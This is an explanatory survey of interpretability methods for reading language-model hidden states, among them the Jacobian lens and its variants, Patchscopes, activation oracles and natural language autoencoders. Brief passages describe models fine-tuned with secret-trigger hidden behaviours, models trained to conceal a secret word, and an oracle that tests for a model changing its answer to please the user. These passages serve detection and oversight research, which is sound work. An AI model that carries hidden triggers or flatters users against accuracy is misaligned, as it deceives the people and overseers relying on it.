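In the J-lens, $f$ stands for all the layers after layer $\ell$. Through attention, a change to the state at position $t$ can affect the final state at $t$ and at every later position. Each pair of positions $t$ and $t' \ge t$ therefore has its own Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues compute these Jacobians on 1,000 prompts resembling the model's training text, and average over the prompts, the starting positions $t$ and the later positions $t'$:

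$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The result is one fixed matrix per layer. To read a state, one multiplies it by this matrix and then proceeds as with the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

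The toy model from the previous section shows what the matrix can correct. When the model stored its middle state a quarter turn clockwise, at $(7,-1)$, the logit lens wrongly gave "Paris". Suppose the later layers turn every state back by a quarter turn and then add the fixed vector $(6,-6)$. The final state is still $(7,1)$, and the model still answers "Paris". The fixed vector does not depend on the input, so it drops out of the derivative and only the turn remains:

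$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell\begin{pmatrix}7\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\7\end{pmatrix}$$

The J-lens therefore gives "France". It has corrected the coordinates without adding the step from France to Paris.

### Why the lens averages over contexts

In a real model the step from France to Paris is not a fixed vector. It depends on the hidden state, so it does appear in the Jacobian. Suppose now that the toy model's layers share coordinates, but that on prompts about capitals the later layers swap the two entries. The Jacobian on such a prompt is the swap itself. It turns $(1,7)$ into $(7,1)$, so a lens built from that prompt alone gives "Paris". If prompts about capitals make up one prompt in ten, and the later layers leave the entries alone on the rest, the average is

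$$J_\ell = 0.9\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

This turns $(1,7)$ into $(1.6,\,6.4)$, and the lens gives "France" 67% and "Paris" 9%.

Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a concept with how it uses the concept in that prompt. France may lead to "Paris" in one context, "French" in another and "euro" in a third. These effects shrink in the average, while the tendency to say "France" when the occasion arises remains because it recurs across prompts. This reasoning depends on a concept having varied uses. If a concept nearly always leads to the same next step, that step will remain after averaging and appear in the reading.

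Averaging over later positions also helps the J-lens detect concepts that the model will use later but is unlikely to output next. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* illustrates this with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", before the prompt mentions sport, and "basketball" is an unlikely next token there. A push toward "basketball" at that position mainly affects later output. In the original paper's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to a single target position only slightly outperformed the logit lens, so most of the measured advantage comes from including later tokens. Those tests may understate how well the restricted versions work, since Anthropic's researchers found them visibly better than the logit lens in earlier layers.

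Building the lens takes one forward pass per prompt, plus one backward pass for each of the $d$ entries of the final state. Each reading then requires one extra matrix multiplication. Far fewer than 1,000 prompts seem to be enough. According to the review, ten do almost as well as 1,000, and even one gives respectable results. The reviewers used 25 for their own replication.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that the published code differs slightly from the formula. The code sums the Jacobians over later positions instead of averaging them, and it skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, whose hidden states have unusual statistics. If every pair of positions has equal weight, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes.

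### J-lens vectors and the J-space

The lens can also be written as one direction per token. The J-lens vector of token $v$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$g_v = J_\ell^\top u_v$$

where $u_v$ is the token's unembedding row, including any fixed scaling that the final normalisation applies to individual entries. The lens ranks tokens by the inner product $g_v \cdot h_\ell$, since the rest of the normalisation divides all the scores by the same number.

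*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also interprets each J-lens vector $g_v$ as the direction that raises its token's score most, to first order, on average over contexts. If we leave aside the final division, a small push $\delta$ changes the token's score in context $c$ by about $u_v \cdot J_c\,\delta$. The average of this estimate over contexts is $g_v \cdot \delta$, which for a push of fixed length is largest when $\delta$ points along $g_v$. This holds even though the average Jacobian may not match the Jacobian of any single context.

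Gurnee and colleagues use these vectors to separate a state into two parts. They define the J-space as the set of vectors that one can build by adding up at most $k$ J-lens vectors with non-negative weights:

$$h_\ell \approx \sum_{v \in S} c_v\, g_v, \qquad c_v \ge 0,\quad |S| \le k$$

The value of $k$ is usually 25 or less. A state's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to that state, and the remainder is the state minus this component. Despite its name, the J-space is not a linear subspace. The J-lens vectors together may span the whole hidden space, and only the limit on $k$ makes the J-space smaller.

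The decomposition is not unique, because the vocabulary has many more tokens than a state has entries. In the original toy model, where the J-lens vectors equal the unembedding rows, the state $(1,7)$ can be built in at least two ways:

$$(1,7) = 3.5\,(0,2) + 0.5\,(2,0) = 3\,(0,2) + 1\,(1,1)$$

The first combination is mostly "France" with a little "Paris", and the second is mostly "France" with some "the". Both use two tokens and positive weights, so the restrictions can't be used to choose between them. The researchers use gradient pursuit, an algorithm that selects vectors step by step, and treat its result as an approximation. It usually gives a less repetitive list than ranking tokens by inner product, which tends to return several near-synonyms.

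The limit of 25 comes from a measurement in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each position, the researchers added J-lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. The median was about 25 vectors. A group of related tokens often stands for a shared category, so these are not necessarily 25 separate ideas. After Claude had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readings already contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists of 80 related words, nearly all the words appeared in the readings within the first few items, including words Claude had not yet read. With unrelated words, the readings contained only about six of those already read at any time.

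### A small share of the variance

The J-space component accounts for little of the variance in hidden states. At the median number of vectors, it explained at most 10% more of the variance than the same number of random directions. Yet replacing this component with another concept's changed Claude's answers far more often than replacing the much larger remainder.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain why the share can be so small. They show that the length of $J_\ell v$, for a direction $v$ of length 1, is the product of three factors:

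$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The first, $a(v)$, is the average size of the effect of a push along $v$ on the final states. The second, $\rho_\tau(v)$, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the effects at different later positions agree. The third, $\rho_c(v)$, does the same for different contexts. None of these factors depends on how much hidden states normally vary along $v$. For example, suppose states vary with a standard deviation of 10 along a direction that later layers ignore, and 1 along a direction that they amplify uniformly. The J-lens will favour the second direction, although it carries only 1/101 of the two directions' combined variance.

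Ostrow and colleagues confirmed on four open models that J-lens directions scored higher than random ones on all three factors. Principal components, the directions along which states vary most, also had surprisingly large effects. In Qwen3-14B, these components matched the J-lens on the first factor after the fifth direction.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space as a "global workspace", a term from a neuroscientific theory in which information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared store that many brain processes can read. They found that suppressing the J-space harmed multi-step reasoning while leaving Claude fluent, and that MLP layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. They claim a similarity of function, not of architecture, and take no position on subjective experience. The main criticism is that the method partly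 selects for what it finds, because averaging over contexts and positions favours directions with lasting and consistent effects, which a workspace would also be expected to have. Ostrow and colleagues, whose analysis points to this selection effect, remain agnostic about whether such directions form a workspace.

### Which layers give intelligible readings

Gurnee and colleagues number Claude's layers from 0 to 100 and find readable content between about 38 and 92. Lens readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers become predictions of the next token. Within the readable range, the lens scores concentrate on a few tokens, and the top token often stays the same across neighbouring positions, as one would expect if it reflected a topic or task rather than a next-token prediction.

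For example, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. Under the J-lens, the intermediate result 21 reached the top rank around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. This is the order the calculation requires, though 21 and 42 appear in neither the prompt nor the output.

The noise before layer 38 may mean that early states contain nothing the model could put into words, or that the J-lens fails to read what is there. To test the boundary without the lens, the researchers replaced a country's input embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and measured where the resulting state lay between the states produced by the two unmixed embeddings. In early layers, the state moved gradually as they changed the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country's state and then switched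 abruptly to the other's. Something does change in the model at that depth, but the test does not show whether earlier layers already contain readable concepts.

Most of this evidence comes from large models, and the Jacobian lens may work less well on small ones. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it performed worse than the logit lens on GPT-2.

### How different is this from regression?

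Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens correlational and the J-lens causal. The tuned lens uses a trained linear map, which captures which final states tend to follow a given hidden state, whereas the J-lens uses a Jacobian, which captures how the final state would respond to a change in the hidden state. But Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the two are the same matrix under certain conditions.

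The one-dimensional case shows why. Let $h$ be a random number with mean 0, variance 1 and probability density $p$. Integration by parts moves the derivative from $f$ to $p$, provided that $f(h)p(h)$ vanishes at both ends:

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh$$

For a Gaussian, $p'(h) = -h\,p(h)$, so the right-hand side becomes $\mathbb{E}[h\,f(h)]$. This is the slope of the straight line that best fits $f(h)$ by least squares. In higher dimensions the same argument gives

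$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the matrix that linear regression would give. This result, known as Stein's identity, holds no matter how nonlinear $f$ is, as long as the states are Gaussian.

For $f(h)=h^3$, the average derivative and the regression slope can differ. The derivative is $3h^2$, which averages to 3 for every distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The regression slope is $\mathbb{E}[h^4]$, which depends on how often $h$ takes extreme values.

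| Distribution of $h$ | Average derivative | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3 | 1.8 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 3 |
| Laplace (heavier tails than the Gaussian) | 3 | 6 |

Ostrow and colleagues object to the Gaussian argument because regression gives extra weight to points far from the mean, while the average derivative weights each point only by how common it is. Hidden states in transformers have heavy tails, and a few of their entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

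Yan and colleagues derive an exact formula for the gap that non-Gaussian states produce. On Qwen3-8B, this gap and the error from replacing a curved function with a linear one both shrink toward the last layer. They think this explains the poor readings in early layers. It does explain why the J-lens forecasts the final state poorly there, but a lens that forecasts the final state well can still miss the intermediate concept, as the tuned lens sometimes does.

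The Jacobian and regression would still differ if the states were Gaussian, because the identity treats the final state as a function of $h$ alone. In a transformer, the final state also depends on other positions, whose states are correlated with $h$. Suppose an output equals $h+2c$, where $c$ comes from an earlier position, both variables are Gaussian with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The derivative with respect to $h$ is 1, because it holds $c$ fixed. The slope from regressing the output on $h$ is 2, because a high $h$ usually comes with a high $c$, so the slope includes part of the effect of $c$. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* makes a similar point informally with a context about basketball, where regression picks up everything that is likely to follow, while the Jacobian captures only what a little more "basketball" would change.

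*How to track your tangent space* (2026) adds evidence that the two methods use different information. Hidden states seem to lie near a curved surface within the full vector space. The researchers split each Jacobian into its effect along the surface and its effect at right angles to it. The second mattered more for the J-lens, contrary to their expectation, and accounts for much of its explanatory power. At any one point, recorded states contain little information about the directions at right angles to the surface, so these directions would be hard to learn by regression. However, they lead toward states that the model rarely or never produces, which makes it harder to explain why they contribute so much to the J-lens.

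The contrast between causal and correlational lenses therefore seems justified, although averaging derivatives does not guarantee it. The tuned lens also differs from the J-lens in its training target and constant term, so this contrast may not be the only reason their readings differ. The J-lens is also causal only in a limited sense. A Jacobian describes the effects of small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the entire hidden state, which is not a small change.

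### Choosing which Jacobians to average

The simplest of several proposed improvements is to leave out pairs of positions that barely affect each other. Yan and colleagues measure the strength of each pair by the squared size of its Jacobian, which they call its energy. A small share of pairs accounts for most of the energy. These strong pairs tend to link a position to itself or its near neighbours, or to involve a few positions that affect many later ones or take in information from many earlier ones.

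They rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B using only the strongest pairs. Their main measure counts the combinations of layer and position at which the expected intermediate concept is among the top ten tokens. Averaged over six kinds of task, the ordinary J-lens scored 18.7. Keeping the strongest 20% of pairs raised this to 22.1, but keeping only 1% lowered it to 16.5. Filtering did not improve the score on questions that require two factual steps. The measure also gives a higher score when a concept appears in more places, which matters little to someone who only wants to know whether it appears at all.

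Removing every pair that links a position to itself lowered the average to 15.0, while keeping only those pairs gave 17.1. So the effect on the same position and the effects on later positions both help the lens find intermediate concepts.

### The R-lens

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank et al., 2026) changes the derivatives themselves. The method borrows from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for tracing an output back to the parts of the input that produced it.

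Normalisation shows the problem the R-lens addresses. The state $(1,7)$ and all its positive multiples have the same normalised version, $(0.2,\,1.4)$. A small change along the direction of the state therefore leaves the normalised version unchanged, so the Jacobian of the normalisation multiplied by the state is zero. Taken literally, this would mean the state contributed nothing to its normalised version. The R-lens treats the divisor, here 5, as a constant, so the product becomes $(0.2,\,1.4)$, the correct result.

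The other two changes concern the MLP layers. Many current models multiply two quantities there, $a$ and $b$, which both depend on the hidden state. Ordinary derivatives count the product once through each factor, for a total of $2ab$. The R-lens halves both contributions so that they add up to $ab$. The MLP's nonlinear function multiplies its input $z$ by a factor $\sigma(z)$ between 0 and 1, and the R-lens treats this factor as a constant too. In each case, multiplying the modified derivative by the input gives the component's actual output, which suits a lens that multiplies a matrix by a whole state. But the matrix is no longer an average derivative, so its vectors may not be the most effective directions for small changes to the state.

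Blank and colleagues found that the R-lens ranked the expected concept among the top ten tokens more often than the J-lens in all the models they tested except the smallest of each type. The advantage grew with model size. The R-lens also detected the concept in much earlier layers. On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens gave "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, and the J-lens only from layer 14. At the word "Verona" in another prompt, the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked "Italy" below 1,000th.

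Early readings like these could reflect simple word associations that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers removed the direction for the intermediate concept from the states at the second-to-last position of 30 two-step questions. Removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction, except in two smaller models when the researchers changed only the first half of the layers. Probes also detected the concepts earlier than the J-lens did. These results suggest that the noise in early J-lens readings comes at least partly from the lens, and that some concepts are readable well before the depth at which Anthropic placed the start of the workspace.

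### The J++-lens

The J++-lens combines the modified derivatives with a more selective average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built it because some positions contribute very noisy Jacobians. They group similar hidden states at each layer and compute a separate average Jacobian $J_{\ell,i}$ for each group. They then add these up with learned weights:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

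The weights can be negative, and in practice they mostly discard groups that give poor readings. The method also filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. The groups are used only to build the lens, so the result is again a single matrix per layer.

Learning the weights requires tasks labelled with their unspoken intermediate step. For example, one task asks for the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, and its label is "heart". The original J-lens had the advantage of needing only ordinary text. Learning the weights also makes the J++-lens partly a trained lens, but its training rewards the intermediate concept, whereas the tuned lens is trained towards the final answer. With only eight weights per layer, the J++-lens has little capacity to memorise the tasks.

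Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++-lens finds intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or R-lens, but present the work as preliminary. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* provides more independent evidence, using the J++-lens for a task unlike those used to set its weights. The researchers trained hidden behaviours into Qwen3.5-4B, such as mentioning whales after a secret trigger. They decoded the main directions in which training had changed the model's weights, and checked how high words like "whale" ranked. The J++-lens ranked the target word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and higher than the J-lens did in 11. The J-lens often improved the ranking within single layers, but it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, so the ranking combined across layers rarely improved. When the researchers decoded differences between the original and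 fine-tuned models' hidden states, neither the J-lens nor the J++-lens consistently helped. They tested one small model and trained each hidden behaviour only once.

### Concepts longer than one token

Even with these improvements, each J-lens vector represents only a single token. If Claude recognises a prompt injection, the lens can show "prompt" and "injection", but the reader has to combine them. Adding or averaging two tokens' vectors doesn't solve this, because it gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same direction.

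Anthropic's researchers proposed two extensions. Their Template Lens derives a vector for each phrase on a predefined list, and their Oracle Lens trains additional models to generate phrases. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) developed the Concept Lens, a two-stage method that requires less computation.

First, it takes tokens from the J-lens's ranking as possible beginnings of a concept, and the model completes each one with the original prompt as context. For example, on a prompt whose answer is "event horizon", the J-lens ranks "black" eighth in Llama-3.1-8B, and the model can complete this to "black hole".

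Second, the method derives a vector for each candidate. It gives the model a fixed text asking it to remember the candidate, followed by the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The hidden states during that sentence, minus what they share across all candidates, represent the concept. The method converts this vector to the layer under study, applies the J-lens to both the vector and the original state, and compares their directions. It then ranks candidates and ordinary tokens together.

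To check the second stage, the researchers split each of 500 single-token words in two (for example, "airport" into "air" and "port") and derived a vector from the pieces. The J-lens vector closest to the derived vector was that of the original word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. When they instead averaged the pieces' own vectors, the closest match was the original word in at most 66.8% of cases.

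They then tested the complete method on 2,400 prompts whose unspoken concept spanned several tokens, using five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The concept reached the top ten in at least one of the middle layers for 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, compared with 21.7% with the Template Lens. When the researchers added the correct concept to the candidates, the rate rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and lens.

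Most failures therefore occur because the model never generates the right phrase. This limits the Concept Lens's ability to reveal unexpected concepts. It can only rank phrases that the model generates from the prompt and a first token, so it will miss a concept that neither of them suggests, however clearly the hidden state represents it.

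## Patchscopes and other methods that place a hidden state in a new prompt

Lenses turn a hidden state into a ranked list of tokens. A researcher can also copy the state into the model's run on a different prompt and let the model describe it in sentences. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this idea. It adapts activation patching, in which researchers copy a state from one run into another, usually to find out which states affect an answer.

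### How a Patchscope works

A Patchscope needs two runs. In the first, the model under study processes a source prompt, and the researcher records the state $h_{\ell,t}$ at one layer and position. In the second, a model processes an inspection prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "x". When this run reaches a chosen layer $\ell^*$, the researcher overwrites the state at the placeholder's position $t^*$:

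$$\bar h_{\ell^*,t^*} \leftarrow f(h_{\ell,t})$$

The model then runs its remaining layers and generates text as usual. The function $f$ is often the identity, but it can also convert between the coordinates of two layers or two models. The second run may use the same model or a different one, here called the reader.

When Vicuna 13B processes the source prompt "Diana, Princess of Wales", it has to combine several words into a representation of one person, and it does so at the last word, "Wales". The inspection prompt lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each followed by a short description, and ends with "x". The researchers replaced the state at "x" with the state at "Wales" from the same layer, and the model continued the pattern by describing what the "Wales" state represented.

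| Layer | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns and queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates, marriage and humanitarian work |

The state seems to incorporate the name from its last word to its first. The inspection prompt doesn't mention Diana, so the information identifying her must have come from the layer-6 state. But her dates appear in neither prompt, and the model may have recalled them only after the patch, so the example doesn't show that the state contains her year of birth.

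The method can also fail for reasons unrelated to the hidden state. For "Paris Hilton", the descriptions went from a kind of pasta to the hotel chain to the socialite within six layers. From layer 7, the model explained that "x" is a placeholder for a variable. A patch at layer 7 leaves the placeholder's states at earlier layers unchanged, and tokens generated afterwards can still attend to them. A later guide, *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), suggests starting with the same layer in both runs, or patching into an earlier layer for open-ended descriptions. It also suggests putting the placeholder late in the prompt.

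### The logit lens as a special case

If the patch goes into the last layer of the same model and $f$ is the identity, the model only normalises the state and applies the unembedding matrix, which is the logit lens. No attention follows the patch, so the inspection prompt does not affect the result. The tuned lens uses the same patch with $f(h)=A_\ell h+b_\ell$, and the Jacobian lens uses $f(h)=J_\ell h$. Patching into an earlier layer replaces these fixed matrices with the model's own nonlinear layers. This may recover information that a linear lens misses, but the inspection prompt then affects the result.

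*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) introduced a similar method at about the same time. Its inspection prompt uses an instruction instead of examples, asking the model to summarise a message, with five placeholders where the message would be. The researchers insert the hidden state at all five placeholders at layer 3, whatever layer it came from. This relies on layers sharing a representation, much as the logit lens does.

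SelfIE also scores each word of the description. Once the model has written "Mount Everest", it may add "is a popular tourist attraction" simply because that is a likely continuation. The relevancy score of word $w_i$ is therefore the difference that the inserted state makes to its probability, given the inspection prompt $I$ and the words already written:

$$r_i = P(w_i \mid I, w_{<i}, h) - P(w_i \mid I, w_{<i})$$

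This filters out words that the model would predict from the earlier text alone, but not facts that it recalls because of the state. If the prompt is about when x was born, a state that merely identifies Diana can give "1961" a high score.

Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on descriptions of text-adventure worlds, asking LLaMA-2-70B-Chat which of two conditions an object was in. The model answered correctly in about 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for random guessing. A linear probe needed about 100 labelled examples to do as well.

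### The original evaluations

Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tested how early in the layers a hidden state reveals the model's next token. Their inspection prompt repeats random tokens in pairs, in the form "cat → cat; blue → blue; x", to make the model output what the patched state stands for. They compared the top token from this prompt with the model's real prediction on 2,000 text samples, using four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 upward, their method did better than the logit lens and a tuned lens in every model, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In earlier layers it did about as well as the logit lens and slightly worse than the tuned lens. However, they fitted their tuned lens to the final state by linear regression, whereas Belrose and colleagues had fitted theirs to match the output distribution. The test also favors methods that predict the output,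 which can conflict with finding an intermediate concept.

They then tested whether a state reveals facts about its subject. To find the largest city of the United States, for example, they took the state at "States" from an ordinary passage and inserted it at "x" in the prompt "The largest city in x". The data covered 12 kinds of fact and 1,453 examples, all of which GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could answer in normal use. They compared this method with a probe trained on labelled states. The table gives accuracy on five of the tasks, averaged over source layers.

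| Task | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Food from a country | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Chief executive of a company | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

The Patchscope was significantly better on six of the 12 tasks and significantly worse on one, object categories. But the scoring favoured it, because the probe made only one prediction, while the Patchscope had one attempt per target layer and was counted as correct if any of them produced the answer within 20 tokens. Half the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe.

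The last main test used patching to correct errors in multi-step reasoning. Vicuna 13B may correctly answer who created Visual Basic Script and who runs Microsoft, yet fail on "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The researchers took the hidden state from the end of this question, which may encode "Microsoft", and used it to overwrite the state at the last word of "The current CEO of". On 46 such questions, patching raised accuracy from 19.6% to 50%, compared with 35.7% when the model was asked to think step by step.

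This comparison is weaker than it looks. A question counted as repaired if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a 40-layer model has 1,600 combinations. The step-by-step answers had only 20 tokens, too few for much reasoning. The researchers present the result as a proof of concept and note that they used their knowledge of how the questions were built. The result still suggests that the intermediate answer was often present in a usable form but appeared too late or in the wrong place.

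### Where the words come from

A Patchscope's output $y$ depends on the inserted state, the inspection prompt $T$ and the reader's weights $\theta$:

$$y = F(h, T, \theta)$$

To conclude from $y$ that the state contains a concept, one has to rule out that the prompt or the weights supplied it.

The same hidden state can produce different answers in different prompts. A state for "Spain" can produce "Madrid" when it replaces x in "The largest city in x" and "euro" in a prompt about currencies. Treating every such answer as a reading of the state would imply that the state contains every fact about Spain that a prompt could bring out.

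This happens partly because, at each remaining layer, attention can bring information from the earlier words "largest" and "city" into the patched position, so the output depends on both the state and the prompt. The reader's weights account for the rest, because the later layers can produce "Madrid" from "Spain" and "largest city" even if nothing in the original state pointed to it. The answer therefore shows that the state, this prompt and this reader are together enough to produce "Madrid", but not that the model had already computed "Madrid" when the researcher recorded the state.

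Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that computation after the patch can add information, and claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of that computation. When the inspection prompt differs from the source prompt, they can at least rule out further information from the source prompt. In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) object that attention can still bring in information from the inspection prompt. They propose a self-only pass, in which the patched position attends only to itself. In most of the models they tested, this method found more of the expected concepts than Patchscopes did. It blocks information from the prompt, but the MLPs still run, so the model can still add facts stored in its weights.

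A partial control is to keep the prompt and reader model fixed and change only the state. If one state gives "Madrid" and another gives "Tokyo", the difference must come from the states. But the states may differ only in which country they encode, with the reader model supplying the capital. A failure is also hard to interpret, because another prompt might have worked.

Using a more capable model to describe a hidden state can make it harder to tell how much of the description comes from the state. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted states from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna into the 13-billion-parameter version, the descriptions generally improved. But the larger model also stores more information about the people and places it describes, so better descriptions do not necessarily mean that it decoded the state more accurately.

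### Readers trained on hidden states

An untrained reader receives a vector in a position that normally holds something else. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that a copy of the model produces nonsense when a deep-layer state replaces a token embedding. Several groups therefore train the reader.

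Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of a model to answer questions about its hidden states. They add the state after the second layer, scaled to the length of the vector already there:

$$\bar h' = \bar h + \|\bar h\|\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

The oracle was trained on about a million examples, in which it answers questions about a model's instructions, answers yes/no questions about a text, or predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded states. One test used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

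Natural language autoencoders, from Anthropic, use two models: a verbaliser that describes a state in words, and a reconstructor that is trained to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and rebuilt states, so it needs no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries of text, after which the rebuilt states explain about 30% to 40% of the variance in the originals. Further training raises this to 60% to 80%.

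The reconstructor also allows a test that Patchscopes lack. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description of its state mentioned "rabbit" before the model wrote the word. The researchers changed the rabbit theme in the description to a mouse theme, reconstructed a state from each description, and shifted the model's state along the difference between the two. The intervention worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

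Descriptions often make false claims about the input text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. A false detail may help the reconstructor if it suggests the right topic. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring at neighbouring positions were also more reliable.

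### Do descriptions convey privileged information?

If a description only repeats what the prompt says, a researcher could have read the prompt instead. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) defines privileged information as information that one can get from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. The paper tests Patchscopes and LIT, an earlier trained reader that receives the states of a whole prompt.

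They began with six of the fact-finding tasks from the original Patchscopes evaluation and added a control that gave the reader the source text and the question but no hidden state. On Llama 3.1 8B, this control averaged 64%, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral 8B, the control scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Beating a probe, as Patchscopes did in the 2024 results, therefore doesn't show that a method is informative about the model's internals if the reader could have answered from the text.

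The reader model doesn't see the original prompt in a normal Patchscope, so Li and colleagues also checked whether the prompt can be recovered from the hidden states. They trained another model to rebuild a prompt from its layer-15 states, then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. This method scored 82% on currencies, compared with 79% for LIT, and 76% on athletes' sports, compared with 84% for LIT. A reader model could therefore do well on many of these tasks by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge, though the experiment doesn't prove that it does.

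To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented people with six attributes each, such as a home country and a favourite food, and trained only the model under study on their biographies. In the first version of the biographies, the attributes fit the names, so a reader can guess a person's country from their name. The second version shuffles the attributes, and the third uses invented names and invented attributes. The table gives accuracy for the home country.

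| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled attributes | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the invented version, both methods scored zero on all six attributes, although the model under study had learned the facts. These zeros are not conclusive, because the reader would have had to produce words that were not in its training data. The shuffled version avoids this problem, and scores were still low. When the readers received states from the model trained on shuffled facts, their answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so they were probably guessing from the names.

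Li and colleagues then trained the reader on invented facts as well. With both models trained, Patchscopes averaged 35% over the six attributes and LIT 24%. When only the reader had been trained on the facts, the averages were 37% and 27%, so training the model under study on them did not raise the scores. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had ten or fewer possible answers, but lucky guesses aren't evidence that the readers extract information from the model under study either.

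### Replies and further tests

Karvonen and colleagues replied with a similar test, using their own set of 100 fictional people with shuffled attributes because the original data weren't public. They trained the oracle only on states from the original model, then applied it to a copy that had learned the biographies. The source prompt gave only a name. Across the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with it, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Neither the name nor the oracle's weights contain these facts, so the oracle does seem to obtain some privileged information from the hidden states.

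It is still far less information than the models contain, since they correctly answered over 80% of direct questions about the same people. This may be partly because the hidden state lacks some of that information. Li and colleagues' linear probes reached only about 25% on a related dataset, and a model probably doesn't retrieve someone's favourite board game before a prompt asks about it.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the published oracles on more realistic tasks. In one, a model worked on puzzles that either contained all the necessary information or left some out. The test used neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", with identical tokens in both runs. This is a good control, because the oracle can't detect the difference by reconstructing nearby text. The oracle gave the same answer about whether information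 was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and never named what was missing. In another experiment, on politically censored topics, the oracle answered as well or better with no state inserted.

They also asked the oracle to detect when a model had changed its answer to please the user. They scored the oracle by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The oracle reached about 0.6 at best. A probe reached 0.77, but it was tested on the data it was trained on.

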